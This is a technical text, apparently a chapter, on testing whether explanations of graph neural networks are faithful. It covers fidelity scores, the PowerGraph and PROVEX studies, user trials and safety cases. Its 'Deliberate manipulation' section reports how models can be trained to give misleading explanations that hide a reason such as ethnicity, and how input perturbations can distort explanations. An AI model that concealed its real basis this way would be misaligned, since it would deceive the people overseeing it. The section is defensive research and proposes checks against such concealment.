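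Software may be able to do part of this work. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to detect unsupported claims in generated text and explain its verdicts. It outperformed much larger models on 12 tasks. It works on ordinary text, so someone would first have to describe the marked edges and scores in words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* tries to prevent unsupported claims from being generated, by building the highlighted parts of the input into the text generator.

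A second reader can test whether the text conveys how the model behaves by using it, without access to the model, to predict the model's output for new or altered cases. Someone who has read the good explanation of the Northfield alarm should predict no alarm if the Millbrook line returns to 61%, but the poor sentence gives no basis for a prediction. The text must not reveal the answer. A comparison group should predict the same cases without the text, because an experienced engineer might get most of them right anyway.

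To check whether the explanation method itself marked the wrong thing, which tracing cannot show, an engineer has to delete whatever the text names, or reset it to a normal value, and run the network again. If the text names the Millbrook line as the main reason, restoring that line's usual load should lower the probability far more than restoring the usual load on a random line. For the basketball example, the engineer could change the player's position. If the predicted chance of a high salary then rose, the sentence about well-paid small forwards would be wrong about the direction of the effect.

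## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

A false explanation can pass a deletion test, so an engineer should also compare the result with the effect of deleting random parts of the graph of the same size. The engineer should check whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly or the network is retrained, and should try the tests on models when it is already known how they reach their decisions.

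### Deletion and retention

Fidelity+ is the drop in the prediction without the explanatory subgraph, and Fidelity− is the drop with nothing else. The characterisation score combines them. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, define it as the harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{char} = \frac{2 \, F_+ \, (1 - F_-)}{F_+ + (1 - F_-)}$$

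In the sector example, marking aircraft A, C and D gave a Fidelity+ of 0.60 and a Fidelity− of 0.05. The score is 2 × 0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 + 0.95) = 0.74.

The characterisation score is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever either of its parts is low. In the earlier example of a network that outputs "yes" for any graph with an edge, one edge of a triangle had a perfect Fidelity− but a Fidelity+ of zero. That edge's characterisation score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5.

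The score does not penalise large explanations. If the explanation marks the entire sector, removing it lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.30, and keeping it changes nothing. That gives a Fidelity+ of 0.60, a Fidelity− of zero and a characterisation score of 0.75, slightly better than A, C and D. Marking the whole sector would therefore score highest as an explanation of the warning. Fidelity scores are comparable only between explanations of the same size.

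Deleting part of a graph to test an explanation can leave a graph unlike the training data, such as a molecule with disconnected atoms. If the prediction then drops, the cause may be the unusual structure rather than the loss of the deleted part.

Deletion has a further problem in a power grid, where a line missing from the input usually means that the line is out of service. Suppose a model predicts a blackout because one line is badly overloaded. Deleting that line from the input means that it has already failed and that other lines must carry its power. A model that had learned the physics should still predict a blackout, so Fidelity+ would be about zero even though the overloaded line was the reason for the original prediction. Resetting the line to its usual load, as in the Northfield example, avoids this problem.

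### Comparison with random subgraphs of the same size

A fidelity score is more informative when compared with the scores of random choices. The sector has only four possible sets of three aircraft, so the comparison can include all of them. The table uses unrounded figures for the last column.

| Aircraft marked | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
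| A, B, D | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| B, C, D | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

A random set scores 0.66 on average, so the best explanation beats chance by only 0.08. Three aircraft make up most of the traffic in this sector, so almost any choice of three will include an important one.

Guo and colleagues made the same comparison on real data, as part of a benchmark on the safety of graph models. Across eight models and eight datasets, they used gradients to mark the most important 10% of edges within two steps of a node. They then subtracted the characterisation score of the same number of random edges from that of the marked edges and multiplied the difference by 100. On that scale, the sector explanation scores about 8.

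The average was 31.30 for GFT, 27.23 for GraphSAGE and 24.26 for GIT. The other five models averaged 14.00 or less. GFT and GIT are large pretrained models, while GraphSAGE is an ordinary message-passing network, so newer designs had no general advantage. The explanation method was the same throughout, so the differences came from the networks. An engineer who replaces the network therefore has to test the explanations again, even if the explanation software stays the same.

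Results also vary by dataset. GraphSAGE's lift over random edges was 51.84 on a graph of Wikipedia articles but 11.97 on CiteSeer. None of the eight datasets describes a grid or an airspace, so the figures don't show how well gradients would work on either.

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compare an explanation's whole ranking with random orders. They remove edges one at a time, most important first, and record the output after each removal until the prediction changes or they have removed 100 edges. They do the same in random order. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explanation's order produces the lower output. If the outputs are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in the explanation's order and 0.8, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.45 in a random order, pertinence is 3/4, because a tie counts as a failure. For features, they substitute values from a node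 with a different prediction instead of deleting them.

The study covers eight explanation methods, ten tasks and about two million explanations. The table shows some of the results for classifying nodes.

| Method | Pertinence of edges | Pertinence of features | Average number of edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
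| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 0.58 | 39.6 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

No method was best everywhere. Integrated gradients had the highest scores here but took far longer than gradient × input, which was nearly as good. Deconvolution, a variant of the gradient method, ranked edges well but features poorly. GNNExplainer did the reverse, and its edge rankings were hardly better than a random order. Good test results for a method's feature scores are therefore no reason to trust the edges it marks.

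Ties pull the score down, so GraphMask's 0.43 does not prove that it was worse than guessing. The last column shows that even with the best ranking, it took 37 removals on average to reach a different prediction or the limit. Designers of operators' screens may therefore find that a faithful ranking cannot be shortened.

Nerini and colleagues left out several well-known methods, including PGExplainer and SubgraphX, because of their licences or because they could not handle every task. The evaluation software is proprietary, so other researchers cannot easily rerun the evaluation.

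### Stability

The easiest stability test is to explain the same prediction twice and compare the results. In Nerini and colleagues' study, the gradient methods scored the maximum of 1.00 because they involve no randomness, but a perfectly stable explanation can still be false. On edges in node classification, GNNExplainer scored 0.96 and GraphMask 0.86. The scale is lenient, since two runs that marked entirely different edges would still score 0.29.

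A harder test changes the input slightly, in a way that barely affects the prediction, and checks whether the explanation changes. Sometimes the explanation should change. Suppose aircraft A and B drift just far enough apart that the graph no longer has an edge between them, and the probability of overload falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. Before the change, levelling A would have lowered the score by 2.12 and levelling D by 1.66. Afterwards, levelling either one would lower it by 1.66, so an explanation that still ranked A above D would be wrong. The engineer should therefore measure the effects again on the altered graph before calling an explanation unstable.

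Retraining is the hardest of these tests to interpret. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) trained graph neural networks to distinguish two kinds of artificial graph. In one kind, links are placed at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links. In the other, new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones, so a few nodes have very many links. Each node had four features: its number of links, its neighbours' average number of links, how often its neighbours are linked to one another, and how deep it lies in a densely connected core.

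Every graph neural network reached 100% accuracy, but the importance that GNNExplainer gave to the features changed with the type of network, the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed. GNNExplainer often gave the number of links, the main difference between the two kinds of graph, no more importance than other features. Results varied in a similar way on randomised versions of four real networks, including one of US airports.

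The researchers fairly conclude that GNNExplainer's feature scores need caution, but their experiment doesn't show that the scores were false. A node's number of links is closely related to its neighbours' average and to its position in the core, so two networks could solve the task perfectly using different features. To check the scores, the researchers would have to scramble one feature at a time in each network and see whether accuracy fell as the scores implied. An operator can more simply conclude that testing an explanation on one version of a network doesn't test it on the next version.

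Developers can also train for stability. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that a self-explaining model's faithfulness depends on whether its explanations are consistent, and that training can therefore improve faithfulness directly. But after developers train a model to do well on a measure, a good score on that measure is weaker evidence of faithfulness, so the model needs a different test.

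### Models with planted reasons

All these tests could miss the same kinds of false explanation. To check, a tester can build a model in which it is known how it makes decisions, write false explanations of those decisions and count how often each test rejects them.

Azzolin and colleagues used this approach to check their Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). They trained self-explaining models to mark irrelevant parts of the graph, such as background pixels or punctuation, as their explanations. A perfect test would reject all of these explanations. The table compares EST with older tests on GSAT's explanations. The "swap" test keeps the explanation and replaces the rest of the graph with the part of another graph that lies outside that graph's explanation, whereas EST tries many selections from the same graph.

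| Data | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Swap | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 12% | 15% | 3% | 49% |
| Handwritten digits | 65% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 21% | 5% | 99% | 94% |
| Sentences | 51% | 19% | 7% | 62% |

For molecules, 95% of the false explanations passed the Fidelity+ test. The earlier example of a model that marks a violet node to mean "yes" suggests why. Removing the node destroys the signal to the predicting half of the model, so the prediction changes and the node looks necessary.

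EST was the most reliable overall, though far from perfect on coloured nodes and sentences. The swap test was excellent on two datasets and nearly useless on the others. Before relying on one test, a team should check how it performs on planted models trained on the kind of graph the team uses.

### PowerGraph: true causes that the model did not use

Researchers rarely know the true causes in real data. To get data with known causes, Varbella, Amara and colleagues (2024) simulated cascading failures in *PowerGraph*, in which the loss of a few power lines overloads others until customers lose electricity. Records of real cascades are scarce and often classified. The simulator they used has produced a distribution of blackouts consistent with historical ones in western North America.

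They simulated three standard test grids and the UK transmission system under many combinations of demand and initial outages. Each graph represents one combination. Its nodes are the points where power enters or leaves the grid, and its edges are lines and transformers, with features such as the power flowing through them and their rated limits. The graph omits lines lost in the initial outage. The graph neural network has to predict whether more lines will trip and whether any demand will go unmet. Where both happen, the lines that trip during the cascade serve as the true explanation.

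The best networks were very accurate, with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.97 on every grid. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for each class, which matters here because serious cascades are rare. For the explanations, the researchers used a three-layer network with attention and compared ten methods:

- saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which use gradients
- occlusion, which deletes one edge at a time
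- GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and SubgraphX, which test altered or partial graphs
- GSAT, D4Explainer and RCExplainer, which learn from the whole dataset how to produce explanations

They also scored random edges and the true edges. To keep the comparison fair, they capped every explanation for a grid at the number of edges in that grid's largest cascade.

They scored each explanation on agreement with the lines that tripped and on faithfulness to the model. Agreement was again a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of tripped lines the explanation marked and the share of other lines it left unmarked. On a grid of 38 lines, an explanation that marks eight, including both lines of a two-line cascade, scores (1 + 30/36) / 2 = 0.92. Faithfulness was a version of Fidelity+. The paper describes it as a change in probability in one place and as a change in accuracy in another.

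| Grid | Lines and transformers | Cases explained | Average number tripped | Closest to the true lines | Most faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE24 | 38 | 3,416 | 2.4 | GSAT, 0.9 | Integrated gradients, saliency |
| UK | 99 | 2,236 | 6.8 | GSAT, almost 0.8 | Occlusion, Grad-CAM |
| IEEE39 | 46 | 154 | 3.1 | No method succeeded | Integrated gradients, saliency, with low scores |
| IEEE118 | 186 | 11 | 3.4 | No method succeeded | All close to zero |

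The lines that would really trip were not a faithful explanation of the model's predictions on IEEE39 and IEEE118, and were only marginally faithful on the UK grid. Removing them hardly affected the predictions. Saliency and integrated gradients gave explanations that were among the most faithful, but these contained none of the lines that tripped. Varbella and colleagues found that only GSAT produced explanations that were both accurate and faithful.

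The results for IEEE118 rest on 11 cases and those for IEEE39 on 154, so they are weak evidence about any method. Varbella and colleagues also suspect that on the largest grid, the network relied on the features of nodes and lines, which a list of edges cannot show. Deleting a line that is about to trip simulates its failure, so we would expect a low Fidelity+ even if the network had identified the right lines. Repeating the test by resetting those lines to normal loads instead of deleting them would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

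GSAT's success also needs qualifying, because Azzolin and colleagues showed that GSAT can mark irrelevant parts of a graph without Fidelity+ detecting the error. In PowerGraph, though, GSAT's explanations also matched the simulated physics on two grids. There is no obvious reason why a model that was merely encoding its answer would use the lines that later trip. The result is promising, but would be stronger if the same explanations also passed EST.

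### What to conclude when physics and the model disagree

The lines that pass a faithfulness test explain the model's prediction, and they may not be the lines that tripped and caused the blackout. If the two sets differ, the model probably reached its prediction some other way, and the engineer should not present the physical cause as the reason for the prediction.

Suppose the simulation shows lines 7 and 12 tripping, but the network's warning depends on lines 3 and 4, which supply a large city. Lines 3 and 4 are heavily loaded whenever demand is high, so the network may be using their load as a proxy for total demand. Its warnings will be right on most cold evenings but could fail on a mild afternoon when maintenance elsewhere has overloaded lines 7 and 12.

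The engineer can test this by simulating many such afternoons. If the network misses the cascades, it needs retraining or limits on when operators may use it. If it still catches them, it must be using other evidence as well, and the explanation that named only lines 3 and 4 was incomplete. An accuracy score over the whole year would not distinguish these two cases, because high demand and overloaded lines usually occur together.

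An operator who needs to know which lines are in danger should get that information from the physics simulation, with a label identifying the simulation as the source. If no explanation is faithful, as on IEEE118, the screen should show the prediction without an explanation.

### Judging explanations by generalisation

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) proposes judging an explanation, without deleting anything, by training a network to concentrate on it and checking whether the network does better on unfamiliar graphs. It should do better if the explanation identifies the real cause, because a true cause, unlike a coincidence, keeps working when conditions change.

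They first look for the connected pattern that an explanation method marks most often, and find every occurrence of it in the training graphs. They then train a new network with a penalty for being sensitive to any node outside those occurrences. Finally, they test it on graphs that differ from the training set, for example heavier molecules. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over an ordinary network:

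$$EGS = \frac{\text{guided} - \text{ordinary}}{\text{ordinary}} \times 100\%$$

If the ordinary network has a balanced accuracy of 0.70 on the unfamiliar graphs and the guided one 0.735, the EGS is 5%.

The researchers trained 11,200 models on two artificial and two molecular datasets. Guiding a graph attention network with the correct explanation improved performance by 0.01% to 10.58% in the main results. For GIN, another type of network, even correct explanations made performance worse on some molecules. For each training set, the researchers reported the best result among the other sets they tested it on, which makes the improvements look larger and more consistent than an average would.

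Explanation methods did less well. On graphs where the right answer depends on triangles, many scored zero. The most common pattern in their explanations was a plain chain of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere, so no nodes were left to penalise and training was unchanged. These scores reflect how the procedure chooses patterns as much as the quality of the explanations. On the DNA-damage molecules, most methods helped a little, but gradient × input made the network worse in two of the four settings.

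EGS measures whether an explanation identifies a cause in the data, not whether it is true of a particular trained network. If the grid network relies on lines 3 and 4, a faithful explanation would name them and should get a poor EGS. The score could help a developer choose what a future network should learn, but it would not help an investigator find out why the existing network raised a false alarm.

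### Checking a single alarm

*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) gives a real example of checking one alarm. Its system explains alerts from KAIROS, a GNN used to detect intruders from a computer's activity logs. The nodes are programs, files and network addresses, and each edge is an event, such as a program opening a file. KAIROS predicts the type of the next event and treats badly predicted events as suspicious.

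Dhanuka and Rastogi's test case is a recorded attack on one computer in April 2018. They removed five edges in turn and ran the detector again. The importance scores come from GraphMask.

| Event removed | Importance | Change in anomaly score | Alert remains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web server starts a command shell | 0.85 | −78% | No |
| Shell uses a file in a temporary folder | 0.79 | −52% | No |
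| Shell connects to an outside address | 0.72 | −41% | No |
| Login service writes to its log | 0.12 | −3% | Yes |
| Scheduled task uses a temporary folder | 0.08 | −1% | Yes |

Each of the three events that GraphMask ranked highly was necessary for the alert. The three drops add up to 171%, so they are not separate shares of the cause. The events form a chain, and removing one also changes how the others affect the model's output.

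The paper reports fidelities of 0.82 and 0.15 for GNNExplainer, which give a characterisation score of 0.83. That score is for a different explanation method from the one in the table, so it does not add to the evidence for GraphMask's ranking.

The table compares high-ranked edges with low-ranked ones, but not with random edges or with a simpler ranking. KAIROS adds up how surprising the events are, so removing any very surprising event should lower the total. Sorting events by surprise, without using GraphMask, might therefore have passed the same check. Dhanuka and Rastogi observed that slightly different starting values could lead explanation methods to select different edges, and one run is not enough to detect this.

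One success is almost no evidence of how often a method works. An engineer would need to test the explanations for 59 randomly chosen alarms without a failure to be 95% confident that at least 95% of explanations would pass. The sample should include false alarms. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that when the detector wrongly flagged a rare but harmless maintenance event, the explanation correctly showed why the model had classified it as unusual. An analyst could easily mistake that explanation for confirmation of an attack.

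### Deliberate manipulation

A supplier could also produce false explanations on purpose, for example to hide that a triage model uses a patient's ethnicity. Azzolin and colleagues showed that this is possible with current self-explaining GNNs. The manipulated GSAT models lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on any of the four datasets, and their explanations closely matched the irrelevant parts of the input that the researchers had chosen. Two other designs gave similar results, except that one design's explanations matched the chosen parts poorly on sentences.

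Researchers have trained models to highlight what an expert would expect while also relying on other information. A chemist who saw the right chemical group highlighted would have no reason to suspect this. Checking explanations against expert expectations therefore does not protect against a dishonest supplier.

Someone who controls the input rather than the model can also manipulate the explanation. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) describes small changes to a graph's edges that greatly alter the explanation while leaving the prediction roughly the same. Researchers are working on defences, including methods with mathematical guarantees, as in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025). The work on both attacks and defences has been done in the laboratory.

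A buyer can check for a hidden reason without trusting the explanation. In the triage example, the hospital would change only the recorded ethnicity in many patients' records, run the model again and compare the scores. If the scores change, the model uses ethnicity, even if its explanations don't highlight it. If the scores stay the same, the model could still be inferring ethnicity from other features, such as postcode, so the hospital should vary those too. The hospital can do this only if its contract lets it run the model on inputs it chooses, and it must test the exact version its staff will use.

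## Testing with users and entering the result in the safety case

Even when an explanation describes the model accurately, a controller may misread it, ignore it, or trust a wrong output more because of it. Only a trial with controllers can show which of these happens, so the trial should come before anyone cites the explanation in a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

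### What to measure

A user test should measure whether people who see the explanation can predict the model's output, catch its errors, and make better decisions in the time they have.

To test whether users can predict the model's output, evaluators show them explanations of some cases and ask what the model will output for others. The cases users predict should include some that the model gets wrong. Otherwise, an experienced controller can usually predict the output by working out the right answer, without understanding the model.

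Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions requires at least three groups: people working unaided, people who see only the prediction, and people who see the prediction with its explanation. Without the second group, testers could mistake a benefit of the prediction for a benefit of the explanation. A fourth group could see the prediction with an explanation taken from another case. If this group does as well as the third, the content of the explanations made no difference.

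It also helps to record each person's answer twice. In *Graphionale* (2026), a test of graph-shaped rationales written by language models, participants answered a question, read the rationale and then revised their answer. With both answers, a tester can calculate two measures that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists in its review of such studies:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases changed from wrong to right}}{\text{cases wrong at first where the advice was right}}$$

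$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases kept right}}{\text{cases right at first where the advice was wrong}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Someone who accepts all of the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

A test also reveals little if the model is nearly always right, because participants do best by accepting everything. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) therefore used a model that could have exceeded 95% accuracy but was deliberately weakened to match the participants' level of just under 70%. The study also logged decision times and gave no feedback during the test. People who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so testers of a safety-critical system should also run some sessions at the real error rate.

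The test participants should be the people who will use the system. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), crowd workers followed wrong advice more often than tutors did in most of the conditions where the AI gave a suggestion. Many studies of reliance on AI recruit crowd workers because they are easy to find, and the results of these studies may not apply in a control room.

### Why ratings do not answer the question

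In the GnnXemplar survey, people preferred text to drawings, but nobody tested whether they understood the text. Medical studies often have the same gap. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three specialists rated heatmaps of 150 cell images on five-point scales, using statements such as "Seeing Grad-CAM increases my trust in the prediction." More trust is an improvement only when the prediction is right. The sample included wrong predictions, so comparing the trust ratings for right and wrong predictions is more useful than averaging them all. Each specialist rated a different 50 images, so a high score could come from a good heatmap or a generous rater.

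In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, pathologists compared heatmap methods in a simulated cancer-grading task and preferred one. Such a result can help a developer choose a display, but it does not show that the display improves grading. Neither of these medical studies involved a GNN.

### Clinicians using TxGNN

TxGNN is a GNN that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug. It uses a medical knowledge graph with about eight million edges connecting 123,527 nodes, such as drugs, genes and diseases. GraphMask scores the edges for importance, and the tool displays the important ones as paths from the drug to the disease.

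*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot study that tested these paths with five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists. Each participant judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct, for a total of 192 trials. With explanations, accuracy was 46% higher (p = 0.044) and confidence 49% higher (p = 0.004), but participants took longer. Eleven of the twelve participants found the predictions and explanations valuable.

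This is the most direct evidence that explanations of a GNN can improve expert decisions, but the explanations could have raised accuracy merely by persuading participants to accept more predictions. Anyone who accepted all 16 predictions would have scored 75%. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a 46% improvement means that participants averaged at most 68% without explanations, or at most 54% if the figure is in percentage points. Both are below 75%. Huang and colleagues write that the paths helped experts find where predictions failed. The best evidence for this would be accuracy on the four wrong predictions alone, but those predictions account for only 48 of the 192 trials, too few for a firm conclusion.

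The explanations were reasonably faithful. Keeping only the edges that scored above 0.5, about 15% of the total, lowered the model's performance only slightly, from 0.890 to 0.886 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing those edges instead lowered it to 0.628.

Even so, a path can be persuasive when the prediction is wrong. TxGNN's top suggestion for Kleefstra syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, was the sleeping pill zolpidem. The explanation linked the drug to the disease through a gene, and although a sedative seems a poor choice for an underactive brain, some clinical reports describe zolpidem having a stimulating effect. This suggestion may be good, but in a graph with eight million edges, many wrong drug-disease pairs probably also have a sensible-looking path between them. A larger trial should include many such pairs.

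Checking a GNN's predictions does not show whether the paths it gives as explanations help people judge those predictions. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* describes a manual check of the top ten predictions for each of 15 diseases. The researchers found an existing association for 31.3% of the drug-disease pairs and none in the literature for 51.3%.

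TxGNN's users can take longer to think, because laboratory and clinical work has to follow before a patient receives the drug. A controller would need evidence that the same delay left enough time to act before accepting it.

### Pathologists and cell graphs

*Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* evaluates explanations of another medical GNN, which classifies breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. The researchers converted each tissue image into a graph in which cell nuclei are nodes and edges join close neighbours. They asked three pathologists to rank five properties of the nuclei, such as size and shape, by how useful they are for telling each pair of classes apart. They then calculated how well the nuclei marked by each explanation method reflected those rankings. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

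| Explanation method | Benign or atypical | Benign or malignant | Atypical or malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | −0.01 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| GNNExplainer | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GraphLRP | −0.15 | −0.49 | −0.23 |
| Random nuclei | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.18 |

The best method's explanations agreed moderately well with the pathologists' views on malignant tissue, but not at all on telling benign from atypical tissue. The network was also least accurate on that pair, at 77%. GNNExplainer ranked first on another of the study's measures, how strongly the marked nuclei differ between classes.

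These correlations measure plausibility. The pathologists ranked properties in general, and nobody tested whether seeing the marked nuclei improved their diagnoses. The researchers would have to test this by giving pathologists the same regions with the prediction alone and with both the prediction and the explanation, including cases where the network was wrong. Regions contain 1,468 nuclei on average, so the time needed to review an explanation would matter too. *A Survey on Graph-Based Deep Learning for Computational Histopathology* (2021) calls it impractical for pathologists to check the explanations for every graph.

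### Over-reliance on explained advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The recent studies of how explanations affect over-reliance test people's reactions to explained advice, but they do not involve GNNs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without written explanations, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared advice with and without a supporting citation.

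| Study | Change | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Explanation added | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* | Citation present | 34% → 77% | 92% → 35% |

The two rows are not directly comparable because the second uses RAIR and RSR. In the first study, the small fall in resistance could easily be due to chance. The explanations made people follow right advice more often but did not help them spot wrong advice. If the AI were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would still rise by about four points (0.9 × 4.7 − 0.1 × 2.3), so a tester who looked only at the average would call the explanations a success.

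In the second study, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model's help. But when they had first answered correctly and the model then gave wrong advice with a citation, they kept their answer only 35% of the time. The citation may not be the only reason they changed their answers, since the advice that came with one may also have been more convincing in other ways.

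In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but their accuracy did not change significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also cites an experiment on skin diseases in which explanations written by a language model increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

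People do not always follow bad advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases and varied the form of the advice rather than its explanation. The single recommended treatment was optimal in 31.8% of decisions, but physicians who saw it chose optimally in 56.3%. They often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose optimally in only 42.9% of decisions, compared with 47.1% without AI. None of the three forms of advice led to a statistically significant difference from the result without AI.

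The experiment is a good model for a GNN trial, although the system it tested was not a GNN. The participants were real users, and each also decided one case without AI. Five experts had scored every possible treatment beforehand, and the researchers recorded the time per case (a median of 106 seconds). A GNN trial would need to add a group that sees explanations.

### Where explanations fit in a safety case

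A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim as a true-or-false statement about a system and evidence as something that establishes facts supporting the claim. "The display explains each alarm" is a claim about a feature, and it belongs in a safety case only if someone can argue that the feature makes an accident less likely or less severe.

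During development, explanations can point to possible hazards, such as a power-grid model relying on total demand instead of overloaded lines. A false explanation at this stage mostly wastes time, because engineers test each suspected hazard before acting on it.

In operation, an explanation can support human oversight, which both EASA and the FDA address in their guidance. The safety case then needs a user trial because its argument depends on what people do with the explanation.

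After an incident, an explanation can help investigators work out what the model responded to, if the operator kept the exact input and model version. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, warn that a post-hoc explanation may match the output yet have little to do with the underlying fault, and that users may be unable to tell. They also distinguish explaining which inputs mattered from explaining how training made the model treat them that way. An investigator who wants to prevent a repeat needs both explanations, so the operator should keep the training data too.

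### Ward and Habli's argument pattern

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a reusable argument that a model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". It uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects claims to their evidence. The main claim rests on three others, shown here with suggested evidence for a power-grid alarm.

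| Claim | What it requires | Possible evidence for a grid GNN |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | The explanation is of the type needed and faithful enough | Resetting the named line to its usual load lowers the predicted risk |
| Right context | The right people get it at the right time and in the right setting | Control-room engineers see it within seconds of the alarm |
| Right format | Its audience can understand it | Engineers who read it can predict the model's response to new loads |

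The first step in the pattern is to ask why the project needs interpretability. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance for the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards with one that cannot allow any accident and so needs to predict the model's behaviour in advance. Ward and Habli also recommend developing the argument in stages, from choosing the data to operating the system.

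Ward and Habli illustrate the pattern with a published system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan into a map of the tissue, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis. Clinicians can inspect the map, which resembles a step in their own work. Ward and Habli argue that this explanation is faithful by definition, because the map is part of the system. Their argument covers the order of the steps but not what happens inside either network, so a visible intermediate step still needs testing. A GNN that selects a subgraph and predicts from it has a similar structure, and it can use an irrelevant node as a code for its answer.

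Ward and Habli applied the pattern only on paper, using the developers' publication. They left trying it with practitioners to future work.

### Explanation checkpoints for the NHS

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a safety case, but neither specifies how to document an AI model's reasoning. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations at five checkpoints without creating new documents:

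1. Hazard identification: use explanations of the whole model to look for bias and risky dependencies.
2. Validation: check whether explanations of single cases match clinical expectations.
3. Clinical evaluation: test whether clinicians can use the explanations.
4. Risk control: record in the safety case how the findings relate to the remaining risks.
5. Monitoring after release: check whether the explanations change over time.

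In a simulated example, a sepsis warning model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard, add data and retrain the model. New explanations then show a better balance, and the developers add them to the safety case.

Explanations are most useful in the first half of the example, where they point to patients the model might miss. The second half is weaker because a better-looking balance of features does not prove that the retrained model misses fewer patients. The developers should test it on those patients. The validation checkpoint also relies heavily on whether explanations agree with clinical expectations, a test that a plausible but false explanation would pass. Gigiu recognises that explanations can be unstable or incomplete and calls them "corroborative rather than conclusive" evidence.

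Gigiu is an independent researcher, and the framework is a proposal rather than NHS policy. Nobody had tried it in a live NHS setting when the paper appeared in November 2025. It includes no explanation methods specific to graphs, so a hospital using a GNN would have to add its own.

### Could testing, monitoring and fallback be enough?

A sceptical safety engineer could argue that explanations add very little. The safety argument is complete if the network has a known error rate, a monitor detects unfamiliar inputs, and a conventional system takes over when necessary, even if nobody knows why the network gave a particular output. An explanation adds another component that can be wrong, and the studies of over-reliance suggest it may make operators less likely to notice errors. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), which discusses Ward and Habli's pattern, quotes guidance that treats interpretability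 as a "soft constraint" and requires a clear link to safety outcomes.

This is largely right for operation, because an operator can fall back on a physics simulation whether or not an explanation is true, and there is little evidence that explanations help people catch a GNN's errors.

The argument is weaker for development. If a dangerous combination of conditions occurs in one case out of 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 random test cases for a 95% chance of including it at least once. If an explanation suggests that the network relies on total demand, they can create a hundred relevant cases in an afternoon. Monitoring has a similar limit, because someone has to decide which properties of the graph to monitor, and explanations can suggest properties nobody had considered.

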